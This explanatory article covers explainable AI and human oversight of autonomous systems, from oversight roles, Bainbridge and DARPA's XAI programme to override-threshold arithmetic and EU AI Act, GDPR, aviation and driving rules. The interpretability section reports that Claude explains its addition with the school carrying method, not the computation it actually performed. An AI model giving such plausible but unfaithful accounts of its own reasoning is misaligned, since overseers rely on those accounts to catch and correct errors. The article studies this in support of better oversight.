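# Explainable AI and human oversight of autonomous systems, including systems whose strategies differ from human ones

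## What are explainable AI and human oversight?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is a research field that tries to tell people why an AI system did something or what it will do next. Human oversight means monitoring a system while it is in use, with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. Engineers and lawmakers often link the two, reasoning that overseers will catch a system's mistakes sooner if they understand why it acts as it does. Whether that is true depends a good deal on the kind of explanation and the kind of oversight. Explaining a system is harder when it succeeds by a method no person would use, because there may be no familiar reason to give.

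### Autonomous systems and the people who oversee them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars and drones are the usual examples, but software agents now count too. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from the AI developer Anthropic, describes an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use, repeatedly planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting. For example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip might read each one, sort the expenses and submit the form, then stop to ask the user for instructions when the company's system flags a hotel bill.

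Langer, Dachselt and colleagues give the usual terms for a person's role in oversight in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl. With a human "in the loop", a person approves the system's output before it takes effect. With a human "on the loop", the system runs while a person watches and can step in. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* add "human-in-command", the broader power to decide whether, when and how to use a system.

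Strictly speaking, a system that needs approval for every action is not autonomous, because it only makes suggestions. Sometimes changing a setting is enough to make it autonomous. Users of Anthropic's agents can choose, for each type of action, whether to always allow it, require approval or block it. Approving each action is a weak safeguard on long tasks because users sometimes tune out the repeated requests, so Anthropic added a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan at the start and can still interrupt later. Users also seem to move away from approving each action as they gain experience. According to *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a Digital Watch news report on the company's own usage study, experienced users check fewer single actions but interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

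Another job is the handoff, in which control passes from the system to a person, by plan or in an emergency. The standard example is what engineers call Level 3 driving automation. FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, explains that the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the user is expected to respond when it issues a request to intervene. A companion entry, FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), gives the example of a system built for motorway congestion that meets emergency crews directing traffic off at an exit after a serious crash. The system alerts the person in the driver's seat, who becomes the driver and steers through by hand.

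Someone who approves actions can often take their time. Someone who watches has to notice trouble unprompted, perhaps after hours without any. Someone taking over at a handoff gets a signal but may have only seconds to work out what is going on. That person needs situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the standard account, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. At the crash scene, the new driver has to see the cones and the officer waving, understand that the road ahead is closed, and foresee that the cars in front will slow down and squeeze into one lane. The driver needs to understand the car at the same three levels. A driver may see that the car is slowing but not understand why, and so be unable to predict whether it will stop.

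### Opaque systems and kinds of explanation

To build a neural network, developers choose a structure and a training target, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the rules that the network follows. Its method is spread across all of those numbers, and few of them mean anything on their own. For this reason, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies its models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

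Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on a road that looks empty to the passenger. If a short list of rules controlled the brakes, an engineer could see which rule applied. A system that simple is called an interpretable model because a person can directly follow how it works.

For a large neural network, developers usually use post-hoc explanations instead, which a separate method produces for a system that wasn't designed to be understood by people. The method might cover parts of the camera image one at a time and highlight the part that changes the output most when covered. The explanation is inferred from outside the network and can be wrong.

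The person in the car will probably see a display rather than the rules or the highlighted image. Interface transparency is about showing them what the car is doing, why, and what it will do next. In two seconds, a driver may be able to use only a pedestrian icon and the word "stopping". Designers can build such a display from a few of the system's internal signals without anyone understanding how the network produced them.

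Other researchers study the network's internals. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, then alter those patterns to see what changes. Anthropic asked its model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and saw internal features for Texas become active on the way to the answer, Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, and reading its answers alone could not have provided it. In March 2025, however, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Analysis this slow can inform developers and auditors, but it can't help someone supervising a car in real time.

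All of these raise the question of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the behaviour, or only sounds plausible. Anthropic's researchers found an example in arithmetic. Their model, Claude, correctly adds 36 and 59. One path of computation inside the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the one. This explanation is clear and plausible, but it does not describe what happened. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from text that people had written, but had to learn to do them without such a guide.

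An unfaithful explanation matters little when a system is adding numbers, but it could badly mislead the driver of a car that brakes automatically. If the car showed a pedestrian icon when it had actually braked for a shadow on the road, the driver would think the system was good at spotting people and would be unprepared the next time it reacted to a shadow. An explanation must also be usable. A complete printout of the network's calculations would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it.

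### What oversight needs besides explanation

An overseer can have an excellent explanation and still fail. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and work out four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, that may mean a working stop button; for a program that scores university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the score. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which they must decide. They need self-control, so that they can settle on an action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy self-control, and so can watching a fleet of self-driving cars, if the job is so dull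 that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of an admissions system who has power, knowledge and self-control but makes things worse by overriding the system's high rankings of people of colour.

Each of these conditions is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On this account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an organisation that appoints an overseer without giving them a working way to intervene has not made that person morally responsible.

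Explanation bears mainly on epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, and mark which of the four conditions each one usually affects. "System understandability", their heading for the techniques of explainable AI, affects only epistemic access. It is one of fourteen factors that affect this condition, and the others include training, expertise in the task, tiredness and time pressure. Besides the machine's reasons, an overseer has to know what could go wrong, what means of intervening exist and what each of them would do. A driver can know why a car is braking without knowing whether it is safe to override the brakes.

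*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that marked student tests, with 82 answers to check in twenty minutes. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted insight into how the system reached its decisions, but also a clear idea of their own responsibilities, a meaningful part in the work, and communication with colleagues and the system. A few workshops on grading cannot establish what a drone operator needs, but they suggest that explanation is only part of what makes the oversight role workable.

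The Dagstuhl seminar adopted the same four conditions. Its framework, the March 2026 preprint *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" call for action. Because oversight must be deliberate, a bystander who happens to notice a fault does not count; someone must assign the role and train the person who fills it. Oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. This criterion is the part of the definition that matters most for explainable AI, because an explanation that users enjoy, or that raises their trust in a system, contributes to oversight in this sense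 only if it reduces harm.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and needs enough situation awareness to do so safely. Error detection is more demanding because the person must recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The most demanding level, which they call synergy, requires the overseer to rely on good outputs and correct bad ones so well that person and machine together outperform either alone.

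They also point out that oversight need not happen in real time. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is overseeing the system in real time. A developer who tracks the same system's accuracy over many cases and eventually retrains it is also overseeing it, as is a compliance officer who orders the retraining. A slow, detailed study of a network's internals might help the developer a lot but be useless to the radiologist.

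### From expert systems to DARPA's programme

The first generation of AI programs was easier to explain. Programmers wrote an expert system's rules by hand, so the program could list the ones it had used. MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could show which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Such a list was almost guaranteed to be accurate. But Gunning and Aha judged in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the early systems fell short of what users needed to understand them, since a summary of a program's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. The systems also proved too brittle for the complexity of the real world.

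Learned models replaced them and performed far better, but had no rules to list. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained neural networks. The abbreviation XAI first appeared in a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, according to the survey *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but it became popular only after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it for a large programme. DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and funded it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit.

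Oversight was part of the programme from the start. It was meant to help end users who depend on a system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst reviewing a program's recommendations or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* states two aims: to produce more explainable models without giving up high performance, and to let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the machines they work with. "Appropriately" implies trusting a system less where it is weak. Gunning and Aha accordingly define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. This is a high standard, and a method that highlights part of an image may only partly explain a system's rationale without meeting the other two requirements.

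DARPA pursued three technical strategies. The first was to develop better interpretable models. The second, "model induction", was a post-hoc method that experimented with a finished system to infer a simpler approximation of it. The third, "deep explanation", altered neural networks so that they learned more explainable features or generated explanations themselves. All three rested on the belief that the best-performing methods tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph that they call "notional" and that plots no measurements. Eleven teams built systems, while another studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan sensibly called for comparing people who received full, partial or no explanations, and for including, as a baseline, an ordinary system that could not explain itself.

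*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, one of the programme's organisers, summarised lessons from user studies with 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for them to help, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder users. Encouragingly for oversight, explanations were more helpful when the AI was incorrect, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. However, these lessons were presented without effect sizes, and about 10,800 of the participants took part unsupervised, in settings such as the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. It is uncertain how far the results apply to trained operators with something at stake.

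Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), a team inside the programme, give a more sobering account in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They report that explanations needed close tailoring to each scenario, and that many agents trained by trial and error seemed to perform very well but were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. Causal models gave the team rich material, but it was not always obvious how to present it. People in their studies formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of the AI systems and often held on to them.

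## Why might an overseer need an explanation?

The case for giving overseers explanations rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Oversight reduces harm only if the overseer overrides wrong actions more often than right ones.
2. To do this, the overseer needs evidence about which actions are wrong.
3. Where the machine outperforms the overseer, the overseer's own judgement is weak evidence.
4. An explanation supplies better evidence.

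The first three are hard to deny as rough generalisations. The contested premise is that an explanation supplies better evidence.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also judges human oversight by its effect on outcomes. Overriding a correct action does damage, so counting the errors an overseer catches isn't enough. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI at work, concludes that testers must also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

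Overseers get their evidence by monitoring, which Gaube and colleagues describe as searching for cues, or signs of trouble, until there are enough to justify stepping in. A cue might be a low confidence score, an output that breaks a rule of the field, or an explanation. It helps only if it reaches the overseer in time and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, likewise treat detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection problem, in which people have to tell faint signals from noise.

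Overseers can also treat their own disagreement with the machine as a sign that it may be wrong. But organisations often install a machine because it does the job better than people do. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that people end up overseeing systems meant to overcome their own imperfections, as in some areas of medical diagnosis.

### Bainbridge and Wiener on machines that outpace people

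In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in which computers handled normal operation and people watched for trouble. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves people with the tasks designers don't know how to automate, including monitoring.

Part of her objection is that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

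Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. The plant has a computer because it controls the process better than the operator, yet the operator has to check that it is working well. That requires knowing how the process should behave, which in some cases changes over time and takes special training or displays to follow. When programmers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person and uses more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since if the computer is there because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting its decisions.

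She concluded that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria that they can follow, at a pace they can follow, even if this is not the most efficient way to do the job. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decision to see how far they agree with it. This requirement applies to how the computer itself works, so adding a separate explanation to a fast and unfamiliar method would not obviously meet it.

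Bainbridge also recognised that checking takes effort. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing, so she wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

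In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people might in principle be able to understand everything a learning machine does, but not necessarily in less time than the machine takes to act. Their criticism may then come long after it could have made a difference. His examples included IBM's checkers player, which learned from past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours.

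Wiener saw that the power to stop a machine is not enough if its operators do not know when to use it. He compared such operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for example, may not learn that he should have stopped production six months earlier until the unsold bottles have bankrupted him.

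Norbert Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines should keep up with the machines' performance, which is an early form of the case for explanation. But he also concluded that where a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, people "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want. An explanation that arrives after the action cannot replace making sure of the purpose beforehand.

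### How strong the evidence must be

An overseer's own judgement can be a weak check on a more accurate machine. Suppose each decision has two options, the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 90%, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 decisions, only the machine is right 990 times (10,000 × 0.99 × 0.10) and only the person is right 90 times (10,000 × 0.90 × 0.01). They therefore disagree 1,080 times, and the machine is right in 11 out of every 12 disagreements.

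The machine makes 100 errors on its own. A person who overrode it at every disagreement would correct 90 of them but introduce 990 new ones, for a total of 1,000, the same as if the person had worked alone. An overseer who always knew when to override would leave 10 errors. In those 10 cases, the person and the machine agree on the wrong answer, so the overseer has no disagreement to notice.

Now suppose the machine also gives explanations, and some of them contain a warning sign, such as a mention of an object that isn't on the road. Among disagreements, the machine is right 11 times as often as it is wrong. So if a needless override is as bad as a missed error, the sign justifies overriding only if it is more than 11 times as likely to appear when the machine is wrong as when it is right.

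This standard is demanding. Suppose the sign appears in 60 of the 90 disagreements in which the machine is wrong (67%) and in 99 of the 990 in which it is right (10%). The sign is then almost seven times as likely to appear when the machine is wrong. But an overseer who overrode the machine every time the sign appeared would correct 60 errors and introduce 99, raising the total from 100 to 139. Acting on the sign reduces errors only if the overseer overrides a greater number of wrong actions than right ones, not just a greater proportion.

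Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell errors from correct output and how readily they intervene. The standard measure of the former, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies to people checking AI-assisted work, is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives 0, and the overseer above scores about 1.7. If warning signs vary in strength in the way the theory usually assumes, an overseer with the same score could do some good by acting only on the strongest ones. The best policy would be to override in about 38 of the 1,080 disagreements, which would correct 26 errors and introduce 12. Most of the time, the right thing to do would be nothing.

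The more accurate the machine, the stronger the evidence an overseer needs to justify overriding it. When the two disagree, a warning sign justifies an override only if it is many times as likely when the machine is wrong as when it is right. If their errors are independent, the threshold is the machine's odds of being right divided by the person's. For a person who is right 90% of the time and a machine that is right 99% of the time, that is 99 to 1 divided by 9 to 1, or 11. If the machine's accuracy rises to 99.9%, it is right in 999 disagreements for every 9 in which it is wrong, so the sign must be more than 111 times as likely.

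The threshold changes when a needless override and a missed error cause unequal losses. The new threshold is the old one multiplied by the loss from a needless override and divided by the loss from a missed error.

| Relative costs | Threshold, machine 99% accurate | Threshold, machine 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11 | 111 |
| Missed error 10 times as costly | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Missed error 100 times as costly | 0.11 | 1.11 |
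| Needless override 5 times as costly | 55 | 555 |

If the threshold is below 1, disagreement alone is enough reason to override. A safety driver should brake on suspicion, without needing an explanation, when a needless stop would delay the car by a minute but missing a pedestrian would kill someone. An explanation could still prevent some needless stops, but with a threshold of 0.11, the driver would have to be more than nine times as likely to see that explanation when the machine is right as when it is wrong. The threshold is higher on a fast motorway, where sudden braking can itself cause a crash.

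Correlated errors usually make matters worse. Fog that hides a cyclist from a camera probably hides the cyclist from a person too. Suppose both accuracies stay the same, but the person is also wrong in 50 of the 100 cases the machine gets wrong, rather than 10. Disagreement can't reveal those 50 errors. When the two do disagree, the machine is right 950 times and wrong 50 times, so the threshold rises to 19. If the person were wrong in all 100 cases, overriding would never help. Even if the person were right in all 100, the threshold would fall only to 10.

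People often seem to make mistakes on the same cases as AI systems. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It used existing judgements to work out what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the AI and a first person. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

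Their figures also show how people handle disagreement when they see the AI's advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases. It disagreed with the person in 34% of all cases, and was right in 21% and wrong in 13%. When they disagreed, the odds that the AI was right were therefore only about 1.6 to 1, far lower than in the example, so much weaker evidence would have justified rejecting its answer. But people kept their own answer in 80% of the disagreements in which the AI was wrong and in 66% of those in which it was right, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Going by these averages, they would have done better to accept the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with it.

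However, a machine that is more accurate than a person on average may be less accurate in some situations. Suppose the machine's accuracy falls to 80% on snow-covered roads while the person's stays at 90%. The machine's odds of being right are then 4 to 1 and the person's are 9 to 1, so the person should override the machine whenever they disagree, unless there is good evidence that the machine is right. The person may also have information that the machine lacks, as a doctor might after speaking to the patient. An overseer's judgement can therefore be weak evidence in general but strong evidence in the situations where the machine is likely to fail, though those situations are difficult to recognise.

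### Whether explanations can supply it

A mathematical result gives reason to doubt that explanations add any evidence. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a decision. They prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has the system's inputs and output, since an explanation that depends only on those two things adds no information to them.

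Overseers are not ideal reasoners, so explanations might still help them. With an explanation, a person may notice something in a camera image that they would otherwise overlook. The proof also assumes that the reasoner has all the inputs, but a driver who cannot see the car's radar readings might learn something new from an explanation that includes them.

One example is a doctor who decides whether to order a biopsy, using patient information such as a chest X-ray, a predicted risk and an explanation. Using the patient's information ideally would improve the expected result by about a quarter over treating every patient alike. The explanations, which highlighted influential features or showed similar patients, were worth much less on their own. The doctor would still have to get most of the benefit from the X-ray.

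*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In the paper's maze example, if an AI system says only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the system also highlights a path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. An unbroken path proves that the answer is right, which is enough however much certainty the person requires. A broken path doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because there may be another route.

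Few explanations help an overseer verify a system's answer. A system that judges whether a hotel review is fake might highlight the words that most influenced its verdict, but this doesn't make the verdict any easier to check. Fok and Weld believe that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. For decisions of this kind, they consider the faithfulness of the explanation largely irrelevant.

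Guo and colleagues dispute that verification is what matters. They argue that information that reveals little about the right answer can still be useful if it leads people to make better use of what they already know, for example by indicating that the system is unreliable. This seems right for the snowy road. A message that the car had lost sight of the lane markings would not show the driver where to steer, but it would be a good reason to stop relying on the car. On either view, an accurate account of the machine's reasoning is useful to an overseer only if it helps tell wrong actions from right ones, and the overseer needs it only where a test or a second sensor could not provide the same evidence more easily.

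### Other purposes of explanation

People also want explanations for reasons other than catching errors in time, such as accountability. After a crash, investigators already know that something went wrong and may have months to work out why the car did what it did, so the delay that worried Wiener matters much less to them.

Being able to explain a result is different from getting it right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* proposes to test the two separately, by switching off the AI after people submit their work and asking them what the work says or does. An accurate description counts as correct even if the work is wrong. The paper cites research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

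An applicant contesting a rejection by an admissions program needs a reason they can dispute, such as a grade the program has wrong. They know their own grades, so they may have much stronger evidence than an overseer who merely disagrees with the machine. They are also concerned with only one decision, whereas an overseer has to consider how many correct decisions a policy of overriding the machine would reverse.

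Finally, developers use explanations to find and repair faults. Faithful explanations matter more here, because a developer who is wrong about the cause may fix the wrong thing. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases and accept that faithful explanations may well help with debugging or with predicting how a system will handle new situations.

Guo and colleagues tested an audit of this kind. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, then asked whether an auditor could tell the two apart from each model's most important internal features. The top three features contained nearly all the information needed. But when a language model took the place of the human auditor, showing it three features raised its accuracy by only two percentage points, and showing it five raised it by four.

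## What do laws and safety rules require?

Most oversight rules specify what an overseer must be able to do, such as notice a fault or stop the machine, and let companies decide how much of the machine's reasoning to show. Laws that explicitly require an explanation usually require it for the person affected by a decision. European Union law contains both kinds of rule.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An AI system can also count as high-risk if it helps keep a product safe and that product, such as a medical device, is covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer.

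Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions stating the system's tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and the known risks of use. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", so a provider whose system lacks this ability appears to have nothing to describe.

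Information about a system's accuracy may be more useful to an overseer than an explanation of how the system works. If a radiologist learns from the instructions for a program that reads X-rays that it is less accurate for small children, they have good reason to give their own judgement more weight with those patients, even if they don't know how the program works.

Human oversight has its own article. *Article 14*, also in the European Commission's text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

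- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring an explanation when it requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what they might take into account. A person can often interpret an output without knowing what caused it. For example, a loan officer who knows how often people with a given credit score fail to repay can interpret the score correctly, even if nobody can say how the program arrived at it.

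Article 14 also aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble, as published on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, adds that some systems should have built-in limits that they cannot override.

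When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. They can do this without knowing how the software found the match, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks are considered disproportionate.

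### Delays and exemptions

As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to comply with Articles 13 and 14. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The legislators delayed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

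The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14, but they weakened a related duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Some older systems may be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. A provider that lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the EU market before the relevant deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting those duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

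Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not apply directly to many of the most autonomous machines. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. The 2026 amendments set up a similar arrangement for machinery, including factory robots. The Commission must write health and safety requirements for AI in machinery that reflect those of the AI Act, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

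The EU AI Act exempts AI systems in so far as people market or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). *Recital 24*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, justifies this partly on the ground that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. A drone sold to both armies and farmers would not be exempt in its civilian use.

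### Explanations for people affected by a decision

The AI Act requires explanations for some decisions under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text. The article covers most Annex III systems. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that software ranked the candidates, that a manager interviewed only the top ten, and that a missing qualification counted against them. The wording does not require an account of the system's internal calculations.

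Article 86 is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear how much anyone can demand under Article 86 before then.

The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides it. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that its practical impact may therefore be limited, since the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, contains an equivalent right. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, is more hopeful. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) insists that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

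The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) recounts that an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency could be responsible for an automated decision even though the operator made the refusal. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court had earlier ruled that a credit score is itself such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

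According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The judgment requires a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen). The word "actually" brings this closer to requiring a faithful explanation than any other EU rule discussed here.

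It does not require the company to publish its algorithm. The court held that a complex formula would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company could work this out by rerunning the assessment with, say, a higher income, even if no one understood the model's internals. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see, in what Data Protection Hub's summary of the case describes as a closed procedure.

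The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" among flawed assumptions in its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The Supervisor is concerned that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions, while oversight matters most in unusual cases, where a coherent explanation may make a flawed system look sound.

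The same paper nevertheless recommends that systems' decisions be explainable, and notes that many scholars favour interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. These positions are compatible if explanation is one aid among several. The paper also recommends auditing how often operators simply follow the machine, having a second reviewer for critical decisions, and including examples of the system failing in training. One technique from airport security inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals to keep screeners alert, and immediately tells them whether they caught each one. The paper's recommendations concern good practice and do not settle what Article 14 requires, because the paper does not interpret the law.

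### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about explanation than the AI Act, and it separates the explanations operators need from those developers need. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist or team up with people such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

"Development and post-operational explainability" is for engineers, certification officials and accident investigators. They need to understand how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, and they have time to study this. The applicant (the company seeking approval) must also ensure that the system records the data investigators would need to explain its behaviour.

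EASA's "operational explainability" is for the person using the system. For each output that matters to the user's task, the applicant should identify what explanation the user needs, then decide how detailed it should be and when to present it, based on the situation. Users should also be able to request more detail. EASA does not assume that every output needs a full explanation in flight.

Suppose a camera-based landing aid loses track of the runway. The pilot may need only a prompt warning that the aid can no longer confirm the runway's position, so that they stop relying on it. An engineer investigating the fault later would want to know whether glare on the lens or a gap in the training images caused it.

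The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation (NPA 2025-07) on formal specifications for trustworthy AI, as a step towards applying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in aviation.

### Road vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in 2021, was the first international regulation for Level 3 driving, where the driver must be ready to take over on request. It originally covered slow motorway traffic, and later amendments extended it to speeds of up to 130 km/h.

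Under the regulation, the car must request a handoff before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, early enough to stop safely beforehand if nobody takes over. For an unexpected event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds of the request. If the driver still hasn't taken control, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down and stops. The manoeuvre normally begins no sooner than ten seconds after the request began, but a severe failure can shorten the wait.

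The driver must also be able to see whether the system is on, off or faulty. The request to take over has to be unmistakable, and the regulation specifies a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The car doesn't have to give a reason for the request, so a driver approaching a crash scene might see the same symbol as one whose car has a dirty sensor. The regulation relies on giving the driver time, checking that the driver is available, and stopping the car automatically. It also requires a recorder that logs handoff requests and changes of control. These records can help investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but they don't explain the car's decisions.

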